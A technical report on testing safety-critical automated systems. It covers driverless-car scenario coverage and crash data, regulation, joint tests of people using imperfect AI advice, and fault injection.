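The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It calls a weakness in the design a "functional insufficiency" and the circumstances that make it dangerous a "triggering condition". For example, a pedestrian detector trained mostly on pictures of people standing up has a functional insufficiency, and a person crouching in the road to pick up a phone could be the triggering condition.

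The ISO (2022) standard separates weaknesses in planning algorithms from weaknesses in sensors and actuators, and adds an analysis of foreseeable misuse. Its remedies include changing the system, restricting what it may do and handing over authority. A developer that cannot yet fix a weakness can therefore keep the car away from the condition that triggers it.

The hardest task in the standard is to reduce the number of dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of. A developer can still estimate how often new kinds of event will turn up. Suppose a test fleet records 2,000 surprising events, and 60 kinds of event have occurred only once. The Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next surprising event will be of a new kind as 60/2,000, or 3%. This works only if the fleet continues to drive in similar places and seasons, and it doesn't show how dangerous the new kinds will be.

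### Searching records and simulations

A developer with labelled test cases can calculate error rates by subgroup. Suppose the alarm aid is wrong in 400 of 10,000 cases (4%), including 60 of the 200 cases in which the patient takes a heart-slowing drug (30%). Its error rate in the remaining cases is then about 3.5%.

The method works only for features that someone has recorded. If the data don't include medication, these 60 errors are scattered through the other groups. An analyst who checks 100 groups at the usual 5% threshold should also expect about five to look unusual by chance, so each finding needs checking on new cases. Combining features soon leaves too few cases in each group, since ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 groups.

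Incident records can reveal problems that no analyst imagined, but they usually leave out near misses, and the reports can be poor. In the insurers' study of robotaxi crashes, researchers discarded about a quarter of the reports because they were duplicates, described events off public roads or weren't true crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Without mileage for each condition, the reports also can't show whether a system has many crashes in rain because it drives badly in rain or just because it often drives in rain.

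Automated search in simulation can find a failure before it happens on the road. The software runs a scenario, such as a pedestrian crossing between parked cars, and measures how close the car comes to a collision. It then changes the pedestrian's speed, the light or the position of the parked cars, and keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a collision. The search has to be guided because trying every combination takes too long. Six features with ten values each give a million combinations, which would take about 116 days to run one after another at ten seconds each.

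The search can find only what the simulator represents. If the simulator treats standing water as ordinary road, the search won't show that the car drives into floods. Some of the collisions it finds will be unavoidable for any driver, so the developer should run a model of a careful driver through the same scenarios for comparison. Because the search deliberately looks for dangerous scenarios, the share of its runs that end in a collision doesn't indicate how often the car will crash in service.

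### How many cases each condition needs

Once a condition is on the list, the developer has to test it often enough. Random sampling is a poor way to do this. If a condition makes up 0.1% of cases, 10,000 random cases contain only about 10 examples of it.

If the system handles all 10 correctly, the same method as for a fleet with no fatal crashes gives an upper 95% limit on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

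The developer can set a much tighter limit on the failure rate in a given condition by seeking out examples of it. If the system handles 300 such cases without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate in that condition is about 1%, at 95% confidence.

| Cases of the condition, all handled correctly | Upper limit on the failure rate | Random cases needed to find that many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10,000 |
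| 30 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000,000 |

A developer could use 6,000 targeted tests to cover 20 rare conditions, with 300 cases for each. If each condition makes up 0.1% of cases, 6,000 random tests would include about 6 cases of each.

The calculation assumes that the 300 cases are independent and resemble the ones the system will encounter. Three hundred recordings of the same roadworks are closer to one case than to 300. Choosing only easy examples would also make the limit too low. If the system fails once, the limit rises to about 1.6%. After fixing the fault, the developer needs new cases, because a perfect score on the same 300 would be weak evidence now that the engineers know what the test contains.

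A 1% failure rate may still be too high. If a condition occurs in 0.1% of cases, a service that handles a million cases a year would meet it about 1,000 times and could fail in 10 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does and how often people fail in the same condition.

### What UN Regulation No. 185 requires

UN Regulation No. 185, the draft regulation on automated driving, requires manufacturers to show that their tests cover the operational design domain (ODD). Foretellix, which sells software for this purpose, quotes the main passages in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The manufacturer must describe how it identifies, generates and selects scenarios, including ones in which the system has to start a fallback. It must also explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage".

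Assessors then judge whether simulations, track tests and real-world tests together provide enough coverage to support the safety case. The tests must also cover conditions at and beyond the boundaries of the domain. A manufacturer can measure coverage by the situations it tested and by the driving skills the system showed in them. For example, a thousand simulated junctions may cover the road layouts well but never require the car to give way to an ambulance.

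The passages Foretellix quotes include real-world testing as one of the three sources of evidence, so it overstates them when it also claims that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. The passages do make it hard for a manufacturer to rely on a large mileage total without showing what happened during those miles.

The regulation requires scenarios for nominal, critical and failure situations. Foretellix describes a critical situation as one that needs prompt action to avoid or soften a crash, and a failure situation as one that involves a system fault, such as a broken sensor. "Failure situation" is therefore narrower than "failure condition" in a comparison with manual operation. A car that misreads a road closure with all its sensors working would not be in a failure situation, so a manufacturer also has to look for such errors in the nominal and critical scenarios.

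The quoted passages set no minimum number of scenarios or level of coverage, so the manufacturer proposes the target and the assessor decides whether it is reasonable. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission proposes judging coverage by the operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario and compliance with road rules, and acknowledges that none of these is enough alone. In another proposal of the same date, the European Commission (2026) encourages manufacturers to justify their choice of scenarios and the total number, but removes a reference to statistical methods for assessing sample size. Without such methods, an assessor could accept 10 tests without a failure for a condition that needs 300.

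Another problem is that developers can tune a system to a fixed list of scenarios. *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from the French transport ministry's directorate DGITM, says European and UN work aims both to cover the widest possible range of foreseeable situations and to establish a limited number of "essential" scenarios. These aims are compatible only if passing the essential scenarios is a minimum requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, assessors could vary the manufacturer's tests within the design domain, at its edges or outside it under the UN's proposed guidance, which would offer some protection against tuning.

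Even the list of things a car must respond to is open to dispute. The regulation describes the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. In May 2026, experts considered whether animals should also count as "other road users", and some questioned whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

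### Crash patterns by condition

Field data can show which kinds of crash deserve more testing. The insurers' study found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The data ended in 2024, when Waymo was only starting in Austin, so chance may explain the result. It is still a good reason to look at Austin's streets more closely.

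*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. Jang used a language model to sort companies' written accounts of crashes into the categories that the federal government uses for a national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covered 828 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024, up to 576 of which involved driverless vehicles. Because companies report many minor crashes, Jang repeated the analysis with several definitions of a crash serious enough to report to the police, and accepted only differences that appeared under all of them.

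Two differences passed this test. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, usually in a left turn across oncoming traffic, were 23% to 46% as large a share of the driverless car's crashes as of human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 19% to 56%. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is one to one.

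Jang found no sign that abrupt braking by the robotaxis explains the rear-end result, because in rear-end crashes the robotaxis were stationary at impact slightly less often than human-driven cars. But this check could miss robotaxis that were still slowing down when another vehicle hit them.

A smaller share of crashes doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 10 of them in left turns, and a system has 300 crashes over the same distance, 15 of them in left turns. Left turns make up 5% of the system's crashes instead of 10%, but it has 50% more left-turn crashes than the human drivers. Waymo's separately measured crash rates make such an increase unlikely for Waymo, which accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes, but they don't rule it out for the other companies.

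The model also misclassified some crashes. Of the crash types Jang could check against other fields in the reports, 74% were correct. For single-vehicle crashes, the errors made the difference look smaller than it was. Jang had no direct check for left turns, and a rough upper estimate was consistent with no difference when Jang adjusted the human data to resemble the places where automated cars drive.

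Some apparent weaknesses were not real. Reversing seemed to account for about ten times as large a share of serious crashes among driverless cars as among human drivers. But all of the driverless cars' reversing crashes had counted as serious only because the robotaxi was towed. When Jang disregarded those tows, none of these crashes still counted as serious.

An earlier study, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) in *Nature Communications*, compared 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar circumstances. Automated vehicles crashed less often than human-driven ones in most situations, but 5.25 times as often at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as often in turns.

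These figures are weak evidence about today's driverless cars. The study mixed them with cars whose drivers were still supposed to be in charge, and it lacked data on the miles driven in each condition. If automated cars did 10% of their driving at dawn and dusk and people did 4%, the odds of a crash falling in those hours would be about 2.7 times as high for automated cars, even if neither drove any worse then. Jang does not consider the turning result directly comparable with the later one, because the studies define turning crashes differently and ask different questions. A developer should still test turns and low sun separately, since neither study shows that automated cars handle them safely.

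### Failures that Waymo's crash rate did not reveal

Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers through June 2026. The crash rate per million miles was still falling that autumn, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). But the cars repeatedly mishandled situations that most drivers can manage over the same period.

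In September 2025, a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus with its lights flashing and its stop signs out. Baron reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called this an "edge case". By December, the company had recalled about 3,000 vehicles after several such incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. School buses stop every school day, so this condition is common, though it takes up a small share of driving time. Passing a stopped bus usually hurts nobody because no child is crossing at that moment, so crash counts miss most of these failures.

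During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, traffic lights went dark and robotaxis stopped in the streets. Waymo later explained that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that so many cars asked at once that replies were slow. A test of one car at one dark junction would probably have missed this problem, because the staff would have answered promptly. Finding it required a test in which hundreds of cars asked for help at the same time.

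Waymo opened freeways to passengers in November 2025. Baron reports that one of the company's engineering directors told reporters at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Waymo had therefore identified the conditions that later caused trouble. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides after cars drove into construction zones. Its June recall report said that cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Freeway driving resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

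On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market.

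Waymo says the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not have changed its crash rate. Even a collision on the freeway would not have counted in its published comparison with human drivers, which excludes freeways. Jang's categories would not have singled out the problem either, because they have no field for construction zones. Waymo and its regulators could find it only by recording incursions as well as crashes.

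Human drivers also enter closed work zones, and without incursion rates for both, nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars do so more often. The DMV acted because the incursions happened again after Waymo's corrections, not because of such a comparison. That is a sensible reason to act when construction workers are on foot in the road and a restriction can keep the cars away from them.

Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Passing 300 varied closures without an incursion would suggest a failure rate of at most about 1%. At that rate, a fleet that met 100 closures a week could still have about one incursion a week.

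## Testing people when the system's advice is wrong

When a system only advises, its mistakes usually do harm only if a person acts on them. An evaluator who knows when the system gives bad advice therefore still has to find out what people do with that advice. Separate accuracy figures for the system and the staff don't show this. A nurse who is right 80% of the time without help might overrule nearly all of the bad advice or follow nearly all of it. A joint test shows which happens by measuring people and the system working together on the same cases.

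### How a joint test works

The evaluator runs the aid on past cases whose outcomes are known, then sorts the cases by how good its advice was. Suppose the hospital alarm aid gives each patient a percentage risk of needing emergency care. For a patient who later had an emergency, a score of 90% is right, 50% is middling and 5% is badly wrong. For a patient who stayed stable, 5% is right and 90% is badly wrong. Each group of cases needs both patients who had emergencies and patients who stayed stable. If all the badly wrong scores were for emergency patients, a nurse who called the doctor for everybody would get all of those cases right.

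Nurses then judge the cases, some with the aid and some without it. Invented results might look like this.

| Quality of the advice | Correct decisions without the aid | Correct decisions with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 90% |
| Middling | 80% | 78% |
| Badly wrong | 80% | 40% |

The evaluator should report each row separately, because an average depends on the mix of cases and doesn't show that bad advice halves the nurses' accuracy. If the test contains equal numbers of each kind of case, nurses score 69% with the aid and 80% without it. If the advice on a real ward is right in 90% of cases, middling in 5% and badly wrong in 5%, they score 87% with the aid.

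The unaided column is necessary because, as with any baseline, the cases that mislead the software may be hard for people too.

Human-factors researchers were comparing people's performance with and without imperfect aids long before current AI systems. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lighter mental workload, which alone would have made a good case for installing it. But in a second experiment, where the aid was inaccurate, controllers detected one particular conflict better manually than with the aid.

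### The nursing study

Morey, Rayo and Woods ran one of the largest joint tests so far. They published it as "Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings" in *npj Digital Medicine* on 18 June 2025, according to Ohio State University's TDAI *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). The researchers also describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review ten historical intensive-care cases each and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who had emergencies and low ratings to the others.

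The study compared four displays:

- no AI assistance;
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention;
- the patient's vital signs with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the predictions made no significant difference.

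A result can be more than 100% worse because the researchers expressed the change in participants' concern as a percentage of the gap between their ratings of emergencies and non-emergencies without AI. Suppose participants without AI gave emergency patients an average rating of 7 and the others a 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would then be a shift of 1.8 points in the right direction. A 100% worsening would be a shift of 3 points in the wrong direction, so an emergency patient would get a 4, the usual rating for a patient who was not in trouble. The percentages therefore don't mean that wrong decisions or deaths more than doubled.

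The misleading predictions did so much damage partly because the software struggled with cases that nurses found easy. Participants followed the predictions, rating emergencies as non-emergencies and non-emergencies as emergencies, even though the nurses and the software could have covered for each other's weaknesses. The researchers' follow-up analysis suggests that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The researchers don't think participants had stopped trying or had consciously left the decision to the AI.

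Most of the participants were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training rather than licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*. Students may defer to software more readily than a nurse with 20 years on the ward, and a dozen licensed nurses are too few to show whether this is so. Morey and colleagues reply that, across studies, neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has also had difficulty with novices, and ran three large experiments to work out how to use them in tests of control-room tasks that normally require an expert.

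Another limitation is that nurses judging past cases can't examine the patients. This matters less than it would for bedside care, because nurses doing remote monitoring, the scenario in the study, rely on data anyway. The small number of cases is a bigger problem. Ten cases spread between good, middling and bad predictions leave only a few patients at each extreme, however many students are recruited. The study is strong evidence that a bad prediction can cancel out a nurse's skill, but a hospital shouldn't use the 96% to 120% range in its own safety case.

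### Why intensive-care doctors did better

Doctors in a London simulation rejected most of the bad advice they received. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI but written by the researchers, and could change the doses. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

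Each doctor treated six patients, and the advice was unsafe for two of them. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and let about 13 of 76 through. The 92% in the paper's abstract also counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion, on the assumption that the colleague would have rejected the advice. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, about 44 of 152.

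These results are much more encouraging than the nursing study's, and there are several possible reasons. The doctors were qualified and were treating the kind of patient they treat at work. They had committed to a dose before they saw the advice. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have made them easier to catch. The doctors had about seven minutes for each patient, so they weren't rushed. The researchers had told them that the AI had done well on past data but had not yet been evaluated prospectively. And a third of the advice was unsafe, far more than any hospital would tolerate, so a doctor who caught one bad recommendation had good reason to look for another. Because the two studies differ in all of these ways, comparing them can't show which differences matter.

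They also measured different things. Asking doctors whether they would stop a recommendation invites them to look for something wrong with it, whereas the nursing students only rated the patient. Festor and colleagues had another measure, which was how far the doctors moved their own dose towards the AI's:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

If a doctor plans 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 500 and settles on 200, the recommendation's influence is 100/400, or 0.25. Safe and unsafe recommendations did not differ significantly in influence. The doctors recognised most of the dangerous advice as dangerous, but the results do not clearly show that they discounted it more than safe advice when they set doses.

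The simulation had no group of doctors who treated the same patients without ever seeing advice. It therefore measures how well doctors catch bad recommendations, but can't show whether patients would be safer with the aid or without it.

### Wrong advice in simpler tasks

Experiments on simple tasks are less realistic, but the right answer is certain and the researchers can control every mistake the system makes. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, invented a disease that people could diagnose by judging whether an image of tissue had more dark cells or more light ones. A supposed AI labelled each image positive or negative. It was right about every kind of image except one, a 40/60 mixture of dark and light cells, which it always got wrong.

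In their second experiment, with 199 online volunteers, people without the AI misdiagnosed 6% of these 40/60 images and people with it misdiagnosed 35%. Both groups saw the same images, so their difficulty can't explain the difference. People made hardly any mistakes on the other images, with or without the AI. Of the aided volunteers, 58% said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice. Their mistakes still became more frequent as the session went on, perhaps from tiredness or growing trust.

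Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used a real model that judged whether two photographs showed the same man and was right in about 93% of cases. In the first of three experiments, 94 university students did better overall with the model's predictions than without them, but worse than their unaided score when the predictions were wrong. As a group, they never beat the model working alone. The comparison with the unaided score is weaker than in the tissue experiment, because that score covers all the photographs, not just the pairs the model got wrong, and those pairs may also be hard for people.

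| Experiment | People tested | Share of advice that was wrong | Result when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care records | 450 nursing students, 12 nurses | Quality varied across ten cases | Judgement 96% to 120% worse than without AI at the extreme |
| Simulated sepsis ward | 38 doctors | 1 in 3 | Doctors stopped 83% of unsafe advice |
| Invented disease | 199 online volunteers | 1 in 6 | 35% errors, against 6% without AI |
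| Face matching | 94 students | About 1 in 14 | Worse than the overall score without AI |

People follow wrong advice that they could have recognized as wrong, in tasks ranging from trivial to clinical. How often they do this varies so much that a developer can't rely on a figure from another system's test.

### Design choices that can change the result

In a within-subjects test, each person works both with and without the aid, so differences in skill between people cancel out. Nobody should judge the same case twice, because they may remember it. The usual solution is to divide the cases into two sets. Everyone judges both sets, but half of the people use the aid only for set A and the other half use it only for set B.

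The order still matters, because working with an aid can change how people work afterwards. Vicente and Matute's third experiment shows how large this effect can be. One group worked with the biased AI first and then alone, and the other did the reverse. The table gives each group's error rates on the images that the AI always got wrong.

| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then alone | 37% with AI | 33% alone |
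| Alone first, then AI | 7% alone | 37% with AI |

People who had used the AI kept making its mistakes after it was gone. If everyone had started with the AI, the researchers would have seen 37% errors with it and 33% without it, and might have concluded that it did almost no harm. Having half the people start with the AI and half without it, which is standard practice, only partly solves the problem. The average error rates would be 37% with the AI and 20% without it, a difference of 17 percentage points. Comparing only the first halves gives a difference of 30 points, which is the better estimate because nobody in the unaided group had yet seen the AI. A between-subjects test, in which each person works in only one way, avoids this problem but needs more people.

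A test in which the aid is wrong only as often as in real use needs many participants. Suppose nurses are right in 80% of cases without the aid, and the hospital wants to show that bad advice lowers this by less than 5 percentage points. If bad advice in fact makes no difference, an 80% chance of success requires about 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.05² ≈ 1,000 decisions with bad advice and as many without the aid. If the advice is wrong in 5% of cases and each nurse judges 40, a nurse sees only two bad recommendations, so the hospital needs 500 nurses with the aid. Making a third of the advice wrong would cut this to about 75, but those nurses would soon learn to distrust the aid, and the result would be weak evidence about a ward where it is nearly always right. Both 500 and 75 are too low if some nurses are more easily misled than others, because decisions by the same nurse are then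 not independent.

People's experience before the first mistake also matters. Kokje and colleagues describe a face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people first completed a round with only accurate predictions and received feedback on their performance. They came to rely on the AI more and made more errors when it was later wrong. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, therefore examined the first failure after a run of correct advice. It also separated wrong advice from missing advice, since a nurse who would question a false "low risk" might still fail to notice that the aid had given no warning. For a rare error, the first failure is probably the best guide to what will happen in use, but each participant can have only one, so the study needs even more nurses.

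Participants should get the same instructions and training as the staff who will use the aid. If researchers stress that the software is unproven, but its brochure calls it clinically validated, the test will make the product look safer than it is.

**Workload.** A night nurse with six alarms may not have time to check advice that someone with one case and no interruptions could check. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation could not reproduce the competing demands of a real intensive-care unit. A joint test of the alarm aid should include the interruptions and staffing levels of a bad night, because a nurse is likely to rely on the aid most when there is no time to do anything else.

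The best outcome to score is the action that affects the patient. Suppose nurses call a doctor whenever they rate their concern at 6 or higher. Advice that lowers the rating from 7 to 4 prevents the call, while advice that lowers it from 10 to 7 does not, yet both change the average rating by the same amount. Time matters too, because a nurse who correctly overrules the aid after 20 minutes of doubt may still act too late.

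### How reliable an aid has to be

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon proposed a single reliability figure above which an aid is safe to use. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the FAA, describes their method. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few more extreme results scored 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below 70%, an aid was more likely to hurt performance than to help.

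Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether software that warns controllers of conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough, so they repeated the analysis with stricter methods. They dropped studies without a proper unaided comparison and added newer ones, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They also replaced the scores with effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is instead of whether it passed a significance test. Their line was

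effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at 4.64/7.11, or 65%. That looks like a confirmation, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from one research group using similar flight simulations. Without those two, there would have been no crossing point to calculate.

The same data show why overall reliability is a poor guide to how an aid affects performance. One of the flight studies compared two aids that were each right 60% of the time. One caught every real event but raised false alarms on 80% of the occasions when there was no event. The other raised no false alarms but missed 80% of real events. The aid with the false alarms made performance much worse on both measures (effect sizes of −2.2 and −2.4). The aid with the misses had less effect, and performance worsened on one measure and improved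 on the other (−1.0 and 0.4). In both of the studies that found harm, people had to do the measured task at the same time as other tasks.

A threshold of 65% or 70% is also the wrong measure for a safety case, because it concerns average performance over good and bad advice together. The face-matching model was right 93% of the time and still misled people when it was wrong. How often an aid can be wrong before it does net harm depends on how much its good advice helps, how much its bad advice hurts and how serious each mistake is, so the break-even error rate has to come from testing people together with that particular aid.

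### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Aids differ in how much of the job they do, which researchers call the degree of automation. An alarm aid might highlight abnormal readings, estimate the patient's risk, prompt the nurse to call a doctor, or page the doctor itself. Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to improve routine work but leave people worse off when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

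Much of the support for the lumberjack effect comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the results of that meta-analysis and shares three authors with it. A higher degree of automation went with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but also with worse performance when the automation failed and less awareness of what the system was doing. The harm was most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do.

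There was less evidence on failures than on routine work. Only nine of the experiments measured how well people did the main task by hand after the automation broke down. With more automation, performance was worse in five of them, no different in two, and slightly or somewhat better in two. In all nine, the automation failed completely and people had to carry on alone, so the results may not apply when a system keeps running but gives wrong advice.

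Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The operators used a computerised procedure system at several degrees of automation, starting from fully manual. They handled failures no worse with more automation, and one measure of their awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems. They had already argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on simple tasks may not predict what happens in a control room.

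Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The plant failed, not the aid. A valve did not close, while the procedure system went on working.
- The awareness measure asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings currently were.
- The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.
- The study had only eight crews in each condition, so it may have missed a real difference.
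- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The objection about the valve is the most important one for a safety case. A procedure system that works during a plant fault is doing what it was designed to do, so this is a nominal condition for the aid. Better help with faults is unlikely to make people worse at handling them. The sample is also small. With eight crews, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is a little larger than its standard deviation across crews, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

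But Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, and they leave open whether the effect occurs there. Neither side has evidence that would let a developer skip the test. A company that wants to upgrade its alarm aid from showing a risk score to recommending a call should repeat the joint test with the new version, because the meta-analysis suggests that failures become more harmful at this step.

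### Remedies

The experiments offer little evidence that people catch more of an aid's mistakes when it gives its reasons. In the nursing study, annotations that highlighted the relevant data did not protect participants from misleading predictions. In their third experiment, Kokje and colleagues showed 75 people the model's similarity score for each pair of faces as well as its verdict. Overall performance rose by about 1%, entirely because people did better when the model was right. When it was wrong, they did slightly worse with the score than without it, though the difference was not significant.

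Festor and colleagues gave their doctors four kinds of explanation and tracked the eye movements of 19 of them. These doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they paid no more attention to the explanations and didn't look back more at the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong. An explanation can even make things worse by making a wrong answer more convincing.

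Telling people how accurate the AI was did not protect them from its mistakes. Kokje and colleagues described the same model as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy, and found no significant difference in how people performed when it was wrong. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, people were more accurate when the AI's prediction was correct than when it was wrong, even when researchers had told them to ignore it. A label that advises staff to use their own judgement is therefore weak evidence that they will.

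People who write down their own decision before seeing the system's advice have something to compare it with. All of the doctors in the sepsis simulation did this, and they caught most of the unsafe advice. But the simulation had no comparison group that saw the advice straight away, so it is unclear how much of the doctors' success came from deciding first. They still changed their doses in 46% of cases after seeing the advice.

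Vicente and Matute tested a weaker version of the idea, in which people did half of the task alone before they had the AI's help. The error rate still rose from 7% to 37%, although the researchers had hoped that working alone first would protect people. Deciding each case before seeing the advice may still work, because it is different from practicing without an aid. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning nurses to record a decision before or after the aid's score appears. It should also measure the extra time, because a busy nurse may start entering any answer just to see the score.

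Asking a colleague is the most promising remedy in the sepsis study. Doctors asked for a second opinion in 57% of cases after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. About 13 of 76 unsafe recommendations got through, or about 6 if these requests count as rejections, but the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. Junior doctors asked far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). The remedy depends on having someone to ask, and on that person not being swayed by the same advice. Colleagues can also make matters worse. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, accepted the unsafe advice when the researcher playing the nurse argued for it.

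Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the technology's limits would have helped those two doctors, but didn't test one. Knowing that an AI makes mistakes is probably not enough. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, 81% of participants noticed that the AI was sometimes wrong, and many still relied on it. Training would have to teach people to recognise the cases in which the AI fails. An evaluator can test this by training half the participants and comparing how the two halves respond to bad advice they haven't seen before.

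A developer who knows when the aid is unreliable can switch off its advice in those cases. Suppose the alarm aid is wrong about 60 of every 200 patients who take a heart-slowing drug. Nurses decide correctly in 90% of cases with good advice and 40% with bad advice, so they decide correctly for 140 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.4 = 150 of these patients. Without the aid, they would decide correctly for 80%, or 160. Replacing the score with "no advice: patient takes a heart-slowing drug" would therefore prevent ten wrong decisions, provided the nurses have the time and skill to assess these patients unaided.

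Such patches work only for weaknesses already found. Morey and colleagues warn against relying on them alone, because every test misses some weaknesses and a patch can create new ones. They recommend focusing on whether people can recognise and recover from unexpected failures. After any change to the aid, the developer should therefore repeat the joint test with new cases, including some where the advice is wrong for reasons the change was not meant to fix.

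## Testing faults, handovers and fallback

Some failures leave nobody in charge, as when a driverless car loses its view of the road or the pilot watching the autopilot faints. A person or backup system then has to take over, or the vehicle has to come to a safe stop. These fallbacks may go unused for months, so a long record of normal operation is little evidence that they work. Evaluators have to cause failures on purpose, time the response, and compare the result with what an ordinary driver or crew would achieve.

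### Injecting faults

In fault injection, engineers corrupt a system's inputs or switch off its parts while it runs, then record how it responds. They should try at least four kinds of corrupted input.

| Input | Robotaxi | Hospital alarm aid |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | A camera sends no images | The oxygen clip sends no reading |
| Frozen | The camera keeps sending its last image | The heart rate stays at exactly 72 for ten minutes |
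| Delayed | Images arrive half a second late | A blood pressure reading arrives five minutes late, stamped with the current time |
| Plausible but false | The GPS position drifts into the next lane | The clip reads 96% when the true figure is 88% |

Lost inputs are the easiest to detect, because the system only has to check whether data are still arriving. A frozen image can look normal while the car is waiting at a red light. When the car is travelling at 50 km/h, a half-second delay makes a stationary object ahead seem about 7 metres further away than it is.

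False inputs within the normal range are the hardest to detect. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025), a European study of airline crews, gives the example of a falsified GPS signal. No alarm sounds, so discovering the error depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness.

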